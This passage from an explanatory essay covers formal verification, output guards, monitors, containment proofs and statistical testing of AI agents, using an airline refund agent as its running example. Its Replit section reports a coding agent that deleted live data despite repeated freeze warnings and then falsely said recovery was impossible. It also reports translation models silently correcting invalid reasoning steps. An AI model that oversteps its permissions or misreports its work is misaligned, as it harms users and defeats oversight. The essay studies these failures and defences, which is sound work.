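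Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies only to the changed version and guarantees nothing for users who still run the old one. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The 239 entry points are therefore the successes from a larger set of attempts, and their number does not show how often Claude succeeded.

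The model of the machine also limits what the proofs cover. It describes a single-threaded program with all its supporting code in one file (static linking) and a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor under Linux. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware as risks outside the proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The proofs used a smaller C library, musl. An ordinary laptop therefore runs different machine code from the code in the proofs. A bug that Claude fixed in the source is likely to be fixed on the laptop too, but the proofs don't guarantee that no other bugs remain there.

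A library that never crashes can still give wrong results. For example, an XML reader proved never to crash could swap two columns every time it loads an airline's fares and still exit normally. Security researchers call such faults logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as conflicts between what software does and the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out by proof, someone has to state those rules explicitly.

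OpenNET describes two further cases in which Anthropic did this. In the first, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the existing public standard for the format. The second involved Python, which has no precise written definition, as Andrews and Zhang explain, so "Python" in practice means whatever CPython does. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the language and proved that it matches a formal description of CPython's behaviour. Over 1.7 million randomly generated programs then ran on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so all turned out to be known edge cases. Only testing could have found these disagreements, because a proof cannot compare a formal description with a program that has none.

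### When the formal statement differs from the intended one

The kernel cannot detect a statement that is true but different from the one its author had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem from first-year calculus, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its edges, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive.) Lean accepts all three of these versions as well-formed statements:

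| Formal version, in words | Is it true? | Is it the theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| In a compact set that is not empty, there is one point x where f is at least as large as at every point y | Yes | Yes |
| The same, without "that is not empty" | No, because an empty set has no point x | No |
| In a compact set that is not empty, for every point y there is some point x where f is at least as large | Yes, because x can be y itself | No |

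The false version is the less dangerous mistake, because nobody can prove it and someone will eventually ask why. The version with the swapped order has a one-line proof and has nothing to do with maxima, yet a prover gives the same signal when it proves this version as when it proves the real theorem.

What counts as a faithful translation is also open to question here, because the English sentence doesn't say that the set must be nonempty either. The false version is arguably the most literal translation, though a mathematician would add the condition without thinking. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a test of how well systems translate textbook mathematics into Lean, takes the literal approach and keeps its sources' imprecisions. Of its 227 statements, 18 are false as written or lost context when they were extracted. A translation must compile and, as a separate criterion, make the same mathematical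 claim as the original. The test has no reference translations, because a statement can have several faithful formal versions.

#### A wrong sum that becomes provable

Translation matters most when someone uses a proof checker on a model's reasoning by translating each step into Lean for the kernel to check. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) found that translation systems often correct a wrong step while translating it, so the error never reaches the checker.

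One of their examples starts from a correct step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, because 3^(x+2) is 3^x times 9. The researchers changed 45 to 51, making the step wrong, and gave it to Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation. Kimina had declared x to be a real number for the correct step, but for the wrong one it declared x to be a natural number (a whole number from 0 upward). The powers of 3 with such exponents are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so 3^x can never equal 5. In logic, an "if-then" statement is true whenever its condition is impossible, so Lean can prove the formal statement, and could still prove it with any other number in place of 51.

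Users can catch this fault by checking that at least one case meets the theorem's conditions before they rely on it. If x is a real number, a value of about 1.465 meets them, but no natural number does. The same fault can occur in business rules. Suppose the airline proves that its software rejects every refund when the booking's status is "travelled". If the database records completed trips as "flown", the theorem is true but never applies to any booking.

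To measure how common such repairs are, Cornish and colleagues took reasoning steps that human annotators had marked as valid, altered each one to make it invalid, and translated both versions. An automatic prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. This procedure exposes two kinds of failure. In an error induction, a valid step becomes a false statement. In a silent correction, an invalid step becomes a true one. The researchers combine the two with the translations that failed outright into a minimum rate of unfaithfulness:

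minimum rate = ½ × (share of valid steps refuted) + ½ × (share of altered steps proved) + (share of all translations that failed)

Suppose a system translates 100 valid steps and an altered, invalid version of each. The prover refutes 5 of the valid steps and proves 30 of the altered ones, and 4 of the 200 translations fail. The minimum error rate is (5 + 30 + 4) / 200 = 19.5%. The true rate may be higher, because the prover sometimes finds neither a proof nor a refutation, and because a translation can have the wrong meaning but the right truth value. For example, a system that translated every valid step as "0 = 0" and every invalid one as "0 = 1" would have a minimum error rate of 0%. A high minimum rate is still strong evidence of a problem if most of the original steps were in fact valid and most of the altered ones were not.

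Cornish and colleagues tested eight systems on 12,784 steps and their altered versions. The four models trained specifically for translation often silently corrected errors, and the better such a model was at translating correct reasoning, the more often it did this. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did so significantly less often. The kernel is a sound check on formal statements, but it can't detect an error that the translator has already removed, so the two together are not a sound check on the original reasoning.

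*LeanSide* (2026) gives a likely reason for some of these repairs. The system it describes helps students with proofs by translating their steps into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so it was about ten times as likely to misrepresent an incorrect step as a correct one. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose (which swaps a matrix's rows and columns) and so multiplying two matrices whose dimensions don't fit. Lean won't accept even a statement that contains such a product. The system was instructed to preserve the student's meaning, including errors, but it also kept revising the translation until it compiled, and it could make these steps compile only by fixing the mistake.

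#### Who checks the statement

No proof can show that a formal statement matches what a person intended, so a person has to check. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude formalised the proofs in a cryptography paper, and most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which needed careful review over dozens of rounds. A mathematical theorem may take up a few lines, but a full cryptographic protocol can require a reviewer to read a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. Claude also built a document that set the Lean code beside an English version of each theorem, which helped, but if Claude writes the English too, a reviewer needs to check that it matches the code.

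### Whether the trusted base is shrinking

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, accepts that AI has made formal proofs common but doubts that they justify as much confidence as people suppose. A failed test produces a bug report that a person can read and reproduce. A proof makes a claim about all cases, and a mistake in any definition, model or checker behind it may undermine that claim. The proofs themselves need no review, but the parts that still do are hard to review. Keles also points out that people used to trust verified compilers and operating-system kernels for reasons other than the proof. The work had taken years, the researchers' reputations depended on it, and other experts had examined the specification. Even then, the systems had bugs. A model can now produce a verified program in an afternoon, possibly without anyone asking whether the theorem about it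 is trivial.

Leip, whose security company Zellic is working on such proofs with the firm V12, replies in effect that the trusted parts are small and getting smaller. The checker and the model of the processor only have to be built once, and many proofs can share them. Each program needs a new statement, but it is much shorter than the proof. Working with binaries also removes the need to trust the compiler that turns source code into machine code, which matters because compilers have many bugs. It also allows one processor model to be used for programs in every language.

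Zellic and V12 have also begun to address the gap between RISC-V and the machines that people use, by publishing a proof about a program's run on an x86 processor with glibc, from when Linux starts it until it exits. This is much harder than the RISC-V equivalent. To compare two pieces of text, for example, musl on RISC-V uses 14 instructions, while the glibc version for their processor uses 316, with 45 jumps. Leip states that the proof assumes the processor matches the one in their test machine, Linux does not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem also allows the program to crash before its main part begins, although it restricts what the program may do in that case.

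Keles grants that binary proofs remove the compiler from the trusted base but considers this a small part of the problem, since the models of the processor and of Linux are still large and need validation of their own. On this point Leip seems to have the better of the argument. A processor model that hundreds of proofs share will get far more scrutiny than any single program, and people can test it against real hardware. (Sharing has a cost too, since one error in the model could invalidate all of those proofs at once.)

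The argument about shared costs doesn't extend to the statements being proved, and Keles's objection is much stronger there. "The program does not crash" means the same thing for every library, so Anthropic and Theorem could take their specifications from existing fuzz tests. "The refund follows the bereavement policy" applies to one airline and changes whenever the policy does. Someone has to write it, and someone who understands the policy has to read the formal version. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report from their work at a verification company that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the model, assumptions and properties. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise some of the company's software and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider the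 bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but they don't think it establishes whether the code is correct.

Keles would stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they have proved and what each proof assumes. For the refund program, the assumptions would include that the mathematical model matches the code and that the booking record and payment software are reliable. Keles also expects formal verification to work less well for software closer to the user. A formula can describe what a database should do, but a user interface is more like a car seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula.

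## Filters on text and limits on actions

A proof about the airline's refund program covers one existing program, whereas a filter on the agent's replies has to judge text that nobody has seen yet. A program can check some rules, such as a ban on certain phrases, without ever making a mistake. For other rules, no program can do this, however well engineered, so it is often better to limit what the agent can do than to judge what it writes.

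### What a program can decide

A property of texts is decidable if some program, given any text, finishes and correctly answers whether the text has the property. "Contains the word *guaranteed*" is decidable, because a program can search for the word. The best-known undecidable property is halting, which is whether a given program ever finishes when run on a given input.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine in every case whether a given program will finish or run forever. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program finishes when given its own text. D would then run forever if H predicts that the program finishes, and stop if H predicts that it runs forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and cannot be right in every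 case. People can still settle many individual cases, such as a program whose only instruction is "stop", which finishes.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose the airline's agent writes short scripts, and the airline wants a filter that blocks exactly those that would refund more than $5,000. For any program M, there is a script that runs M and, if M finishes, refunds $6,000. This script exceeds the limit exactly when M finishes, so a filter that classified every script correctly would solve the halting problem. Rice's original theorem concerned the results that programs return, but a script can do damage without returning a result, so Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for the actions that programs perform.

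Small changes to a rule can move it from one side of the line to the other:

| What the rule forbids | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any phrase on a fixed list | Yes | A program can search for each phrase |
| False statements about whole numbers that use only addition | Yes | A known procedure settles every such statement |
| The same, with multiplication as well | No | By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can list all the true ones |
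| Scripts that would ever refund more than $5,000 | No | The halting problem |
| The same, if every script stops within a number of steps that its text determines | Yes | A program can run the script in a simulation and look |

### When an exact filter exists

A guard is a program that reads a finished output, along with the prompt that led to it, and passes or blocks the output. An exact guard, in the sense defined earlier, is both sound and permissive, so it blocks the forbidden outputs and nothing else. The main theorem of Amer and colleagues describes when an exact guard can exist. It treats the policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and assumes that the model can emit every finite text, given the right prompt and the right random draws. Under these assumptions:

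- For a decidable policy there is an exact guard, and for an undecidable one there is none.
- With an undecidable policy, no guard makes only a finite number of errors. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must also block an infinite number of permitted texts, and a guard that never blocks a permitted text must let through an infinite number of forbidden ones.

One direction of the first claim is easy to prove. If some program decides the policy, a guard can run that program and block whatever it identifies as forbidden.

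For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists, and take any text w. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so we look for a prompt that can produce w. We list all pairs of a prompt and a sequence of random draws, and run the model on each pair in turn until one yields w. The search always ends because the model can emit every text. We then give the guard that prompt and w. An exact guard blocks w if and only if w is forbidden, so the search and the guard together form a program that decides the policy. If the policy is undecidable, no such program exists, so no exact guard can exist either.

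The proof of the second claim uses the same combined program. If the program's verdicts were wrong for only finitely many texts, someone could store those texts in a list and reverse the verdict for each. The patched program would then decide the policy, which is impossible, so the original program must be wrong for infinitely many texts. A sound guard passes nothing forbidden, so its errors are all permitted outputs that it blocks. For a permissive guard, the errors are all forbidden outputs that it passes.

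The proof does not depend on how the guard works, so using a language model as the guard does not help. Making the guard random does not help either, since for an undecidable policy every random guard has some output on which it errs at least half the time. Training the model to produce only permitted text also does not help. Amer and colleagues prove that a model that emits only true sentences of arithmetic must leave out infinitely many true ones. They also show that, if the policy forbids infinitely many texts, no program can determine from a guard's code whether the guard is sound. A vendor may still be able to prove that a particular guard is sound, but a buyer cannot have a test that works on every guard.

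### How far the assumptions hold

Deployed models stop at a maximum length, so they have only finitely many possible outputs. A finite list of the forbidden ones decides the policy, so an exact guard exists and the theorem, strictly speaking, does not apply. But knowing that the list exists doesn't help anyone write it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token replies has 5,001 digits. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no program can take an arbitrary length limit and produce the matching exact guard. Such a program would decide the policy, because we could build the guard for the length of any text and run it on that text. A usable exact guard may still exist for a particular limit and policy.

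Whether a model can emit every text depends on the decoder. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in theory a model that samples from the full vocabulary could produce any text. A decoder that keeps only the highest-ranked tokens may rule some texts out, and computers also round very small probabilities down to zero. However, the impossibility result requires only that the model can emit one family of texts that encodes the halting problem, such as the refund scripts above, one for each program M. Apart from the length limit, this is a modest requirement for a coding agent.

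I think real rules most often break the assumption that the policy is a fixed set of texts. "You can claim until the day you leave" is correct for a customer who has not travelled and wrong for one who has, so no list of forbidden sentences can settle whether it is misleading. The airline could fix this by applying the rule to the reply, the booking record and the date together. But nobody has defined "misleading" precisely enough for it to be decidable or undecidable, so the theorem does not yet apply to it. For harmful advice, Amer and colleagues prove that no exact guard can identify every message that leads its recipient to a harmful action, but only for an imaginary recipient who carries out any encoded program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

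### Why the theorem sets no minimum error rate

A guard can be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still almost never make a mistake in use, because the model may hardly ever produce any of them. Amer and colleagues show this with a construction. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of texts accounts for, say, 99% of what the model produces. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than 1% of the time. The construction works for every policy, including undecidable ones.

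Somebody still has to label the texts in the set correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single program can do that for every possible set. If the airline's agent answers mostly from 500 standard replies, the staff could read them all in a few days, but if it writes freely, almost no reply will occur twice and the set will be far too large to read. An imperfect filter can still be useful, and how often a particular filter fails has to be measured.

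A filter's average accuracy on ordinary traffic does not limit the damage when somebody is trying to obtain a forbidden output. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is hostile, that one hostile attempt in 20 succeeds, and that each success costs the airline at least $2,000. The expected loss is then at least 0.001 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $0.10 per conversation, or $100,000 per million conversations, even if the filter is almost always right about ordinary customers. The same calculation applies to decidable policies.

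Blocking more text does not necessarily make a filter safer. If the airline's filter stops every reply that mentions a claims deadline, customers will receive no wrong deadlines, but they will also not learn that their right to a refund ends when they travel. Amer and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a strict filter is safe needs to consider what it withholds, though they offer no evidence that any particular filter has withheld something important.

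### Certifying a whole model

Some proposals would have a verifier examine the model itself and certify that it always behaves acceptably, instead of checking outputs one at a time. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no such verifier can have all three of these properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system, meaning one that fails the stated standard of behaviour.
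- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned system. This is permissiveness, applied to systems instead of outputs.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

The first of Agarwal's two reasons is computational. Verifying even simple properties of ordinary neural networks over all inputs is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Rice's theorem makes verification undecidable for idealised models that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited context and numerical precision, so only the NP-hardness applies to them.

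The other reason is statistical. Agarwal's example is a system with a single parameter θ that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Suppose a verifier tests the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but both output 1 on all nine tests. A sound verifier therefore has to reject both, along with all the other aligned systems, with θ between 0 and 0.05. In general, a verifier that runs n tests can wrongly reject aligned systems across a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

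This second, statistical argument applies to anyone who can only test a model from outside, such as a customer, but not to a developer who can inspect its parameters. Under Agarwal's definition, a verifier receives the system itself, which here is just the number θ. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and very fast. The trilemma still holds because the computational argument alone rules out having all three properties, provided that P ≠ NP, the standard but unproved assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

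A verification method can have any two of the three properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete for some properties of small networks but can take impractically long. Interval bound propagation follows a whole range of inputs through the network and computes a limit that the output cannot cross. It is sound and fast but often fails to reach a verdict. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, and this method could certify up to 49% of the region but not 64% or more. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the property may be false in part of the square. Approving every model that scores above a threshold on a benchmark is fast and can be lenient enough to reject no aligned system, but it isn't sound.

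### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

If a system is allowed to answer "don't know", it can avoid every false statement by never answering. The interesting question is how much it can answer without ever being wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a limit on this, using strict definitions of three terms:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
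- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate. Their grounds for the assumption don't matter.
- A system is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

No system can be all three. In the simplest version of the proof, a system A receives a program and answers whether it finishes on every input, and A itself always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, which takes any program P as its input:

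1. G runs A on P.
2. If A answers that P always finishes, G runs P on P's own text and returns something different from P's result.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops.

If A is accurate, G always finishes, because G runs P only after A has correctly answered that P finishes, and otherwise stops at once. But A can't answer that G always finishes. If it did, G, when run on its own text, would have to return a result different from the one it returns. A can't answer that G does not always finish either, because that would be false, so A has to abstain. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can use that as a premise to prove in a few lines that G always finishes.

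Retraining A to handle G produces a new system with its own G. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to random systems and to other properties, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also give a version with time limits. For any limit T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not finish within T steps, but A has to run for nearly T steps before it can answer. Unlike many undecidability results, this version applies to systems with finite running time.

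The result depends heavily on how "human-level" is defined. A system that solved every problem in mathematics and engineering except G would not meet the definition. People would probably fail a similar test, since nobody could correctly predict a program that simulated them and did the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, so the result doesn't rule out the airline's agent being right about every bereavement fare.

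### Stopping an action without predicting it

A guard has to work out from a script's text what the script will do. A monitor avoids this problem because it receives each action just before the software carries it out and can stop the program at that point. In the earlier example, where a script runs M and refunds $6,000 if M finishes, the monitor lets the script run and blocks the refund request if it arrives. If M never finishes, the script never requests the refund, so the monitor doesn't have to predict whether M will finish.

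Amer and colleagues prove a second theorem, about monitors. The policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and any longer sequence that begins with a forbidden one is also forbidden, because later actions cannot undo a violation. They show that an exact monitor exists if and only if a program can decide whether a finite sequence is forbidden. The proof follows that of the guard theorem, because the sequences that a monitor allows to run to the end form a decidable set, and for an exact monitor these are exactly the permitted sequences.

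The condition is easy to meet for a fixed list of forbidden actions, because the monitor can look up the next action in the list. The monitor can also take earlier actions into account. For example, it can add up refunds as they occur and stop the second of the two $1,000 payments that got past the airline's simpler check. The guarantee holds only if someone has specified the forbidden actions exactly, and the monitor receives every action and can stop each one in time.

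Monitors lose this advantage when the harm lies in what a message says. A monitor can stop a reply to a customer, but to enforce the rule "send no misleading reply", it has to assess whether the text is misleading, which is the same problem a guard faces. A monitor that can only stop actions also can't make required ones happen, so while it can ensure that no customer receives too much, it can't ensure that every bereaved customer eventually receives what the airline owes her.

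### Proving the software around the agent

A monitor is ordinary software and may have bugs. Moon and Varshney address this with containment verification, which proves that the software around the model enforces its policy. The proof treats the model as a procedure with unspecified contents, which may return any action of the permitted types at any moment, so the result holds whether the model is well-behaved, broken or hostile.

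Their theorem relates two descriptions of the software. One is a simplified model of what it should do, and the other describes in detail how it operates. The theorem assumes that:

- The simplified model never breaks the policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
- The two descriptions start in matching states, and every step in the detailed description has a matching step in the simplified one, for the same action and with a matching effect.
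- Whenever a step in the simplified model obeys the policy, the matching step in the detailed description does too.

The starting states match, so the first detailed step has a permitted counterpart and is itself permitted. That step leads to a new pair of matching states, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. To extend this result to the running system, Moon and Varshney must also assume what they call effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified software.

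They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework with four types of action. Proofs checked by the verification program Dafny establish that the agent can read files only inside its own workspace, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Language models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs. In one configuration, the template for safety properties had no suitable entry for something the agent could do. The model left the nearest entry blank, so the safety condition was true only because it applied to nothing. All the automatic quality checks still passed. A refund rule for "travelled" bookings has the same fault if the database records them as "flown".

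The theorem doesn't cover truthfulness because Moon and Varshney's policies are conditions on an action's type, arguments and effect, and on the state of the system. Under such a policy, a reply to a customer is a string of characters with a destination. A condition can require that the string go to the customer who asked or contain no card number. Whether the reply's claims are true depends on what the words mean and on facts about the world, which the formal description doesn't include.

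Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem but less clearly so of effect exclusivity, because a more capable model is more likely to find a flaw in the operating system or the Python runtime that lets it act without going through the verified software. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox, which isolates the whole agent process from the rest of the computer, to limit the damage if this happens.

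### A refund cap in the prompt and in code

The airline can put its cap in the system prompt: "Never refund more than the customer paid." Suppose this instruction reduces excessive refunds to one in 100,000 conversations. Over a million conversations, the airline should expect about ten such refunds, and the chance of having none is about one in 22,000. The instruction also doesn't limit the size of those refunds.

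The alternative is to put the cap in the payment software, which would handle each request as follows:

1. Look up what the customer paid and what the airline has already refunded on the booking.
2. Add the requested amount to the earlier refunds.
3. If the total exceeds the payment, reject the request and send the agent an error message.
4. Otherwise, record the refund and pay it. No other request for the same booking may run between steps 1 and 4, or two simultaneous requests could both pass.

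Suppose the customer paid $1,240 and has already received the $380 she was owed. A request for another $900 would bring the total to $1,280, so the software rejects it, regardless of what the model wrote or why. A request for $860 would bring the total to $1,240, so it passes, although she is owed nothing more. The cap guarantees only that refunds on a ticket never exceed its price. It would also let the agent refund 10,000 such tickets in full, for a total of $12.4 million, so the airline needs a daily limit as well.

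A narrower set of actions gives a stronger guarantee. If the agent can request only "bereavement refund for this booking" and the software calculates the amount from the fare table, the agent cannot specify a wrong amount. Moon and Varshney point out that a proof about the action types guarantees very little if one of the permitted actions is to run any command on the computer.

Many agents still rely on instructions where a check in code would be possible. In a widely used test of airline agents, the prompt tells the model to list the details of any booking change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it, according to *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025). The policy document for that test's successor warns twice that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) adds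 the missing check, a gate that compares every booking change with 16 rules and the current database before the change takes effect. The agent's own model derived the rules from the policy document in a single call. The gate enforced these rules reliably, but the rules themselves were slightly wrong, giving the correct verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases.

*PROBE* (2026) gives some idea of how many business rules code can check. Its simulated flight-booking agent has 20 policies, and fixed procedures check 16 of them, including passenger limits, connection times and restricted destinations. The other four originally needed a language model's judgment, including whether the agent had disclosed internal pricing and whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change. A redesign could let code check the confirmation rule too. Deciding whether "sounds good, I suppose" counts as consent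 requires interpretation, but if the customer has to press a button that the agent cannot press, the booking software only needs to check that she pressed it.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live data despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application with the agent from Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it. SaaStr reports that the deleted database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

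The warnings were text in the model's input and may have made a deletion less likely, but the agent had permission to delete the data throughout. At the time, Replit applications used a single database for both development and live customer data, so an agent that needed to edit test records could also erase real ones. According to Fortune (2025), the agent afterwards generated a message admitting to running unauthorised commands and "panicking" when its queries returned nothing. Because that message is also generated text, it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

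The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work. He tried anyway and recovered it, but if he had believed the agent, the loss could have been permanent. Removing the agent's permission to delete live data would have prevented the deletion, but not the false statement.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the two databases "to prevent this categorically" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can view only a read-only copy of it. Changes to the live database's structure take effect when the user publishes a new version, after the user has been warned about possible data loss and has approved the changes. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss, although SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a code freeze. Other platforms have had similar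 losses. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

Replit's restriction is a much stronger safeguard than the eleven warnings, but it applies only to the agent's own actions. The agent also writes the application, which runs with its own connection to the live database once the user publishes it. A faulty clean-up routine written by the agent can then delete customer records. By Rice's theorem, no filter can identify every such routine from its code without also blocking harmless ones. The user could instead give the published application a database account without permission to delete records, or require a person to approve each deletion.

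## What testing and statistics can guarantee

The airline's payment software can enforce a cap on every refund, but nobody knows how to write an equivalent check for the agent's advice. The airline can measure how often the advice is wrong. Statistics can turn these measurements into guarantees about future conversations, as long as those conversations resemble the tested ones. These guarantees are distributional, in Moon and Varshney's terms, and don't identify which conversations will contain failures.

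### How much a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose the agent gives a wrong answer with probability p in each conversation, and the airline tests it on n independent draws from live traffic. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the airline can reject every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value it cannot reject satisfies

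(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures this still allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An airline that handles a million conversations a day could therefore pass all 10,000 tests and still give 300 wrong answers a day. One failure among the 10,000 would raise the bound from 0.03% to about 0.047%. The 95% means that the method produces a bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is.

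The formula is easy to misapply. If the airline gets its 10,000 results by asking 100 questions 100 times each, an agent that always answers the same question the same way could still be wrong on up to 3% of questions. If the scorers notice only half of the wrong answers, the bound doubles to 0.06%. The bound also applies to the whole mix of conversations, not to each topic within it. If only 20 of the 10,000 tests concerned bereavement fares, the agent could be wrong about those fares up to 14% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

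### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need failure rates far lower than any that a table like this can cover. Civil aircraft, for example, are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and setting this to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ. Supporting a rate of one per billion hours therefore takes 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) of testing without a failure. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

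Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. They show that fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Each fix divided the failure rate by about four, so 23 fixes would reach the target if the trend continued. But each fix also makes the next bug harder to find. Across six such programs, the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

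These figures assume a system that processes ten inputs a second and tests that run no faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubt that many real-time systems are like this, because slower systems usually need longer to process each input.

#### What earlier evidence can add

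Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, and a good track record might seem to justify less testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate how much less. They represent an observer's opinion about the failure rate as a probability distribution with two parameters, a and b, and update it with Bayes' theorem. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability of another t hours without one is

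((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer with no prior opinion, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that the system will run for another 1,000 without failure. With a = 1, the parameter b acts as a number of failure-free test hours that the observer assumes before testing begins. An observer who believes, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that the system has an even chance of running a million more without failure must have started with b = 999,000, so the test contributed almost nothing to that belief.

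Littlewood and Strigini look for evidence that could justify such a credit and find little. Suppose a development method has produced ten systems, all of which met their targets. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the eleventh system will also meet its target is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that it won't. Separate teams could also write three versions of a program. If each version failed on one input in 1,000 and the failures were independent, all three would fail together only once in a billion inputs. In experiments, however, the gain was much smaller than independence would imply, because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are difficult for everyone. Combining such evidence supports a stronger claim than any single piece does, but not one several orders of magnitude stronger.

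The aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical target for software errors because no available method could show that software met one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which forced them to add separate protection.

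Computers have since become much faster, so a company can now run millions of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits, but point out that the main doubt then is whether the test environment and scoring are right. They also deny having set the fixed numerical limit that other writers often attribute to them.

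Their later paper puts more weight on evidence that a program has no faults, which is different from evidence that it rarely fails. A short program can plausibly be free of faults, and a proof raises the probability that it is. This approach could work for the airline's refund cap, but it can't work in the same way for a model that samples from its full vocabulary, because every possible wrong reply has a probability above zero.

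### Calculating the probability of a bad reply

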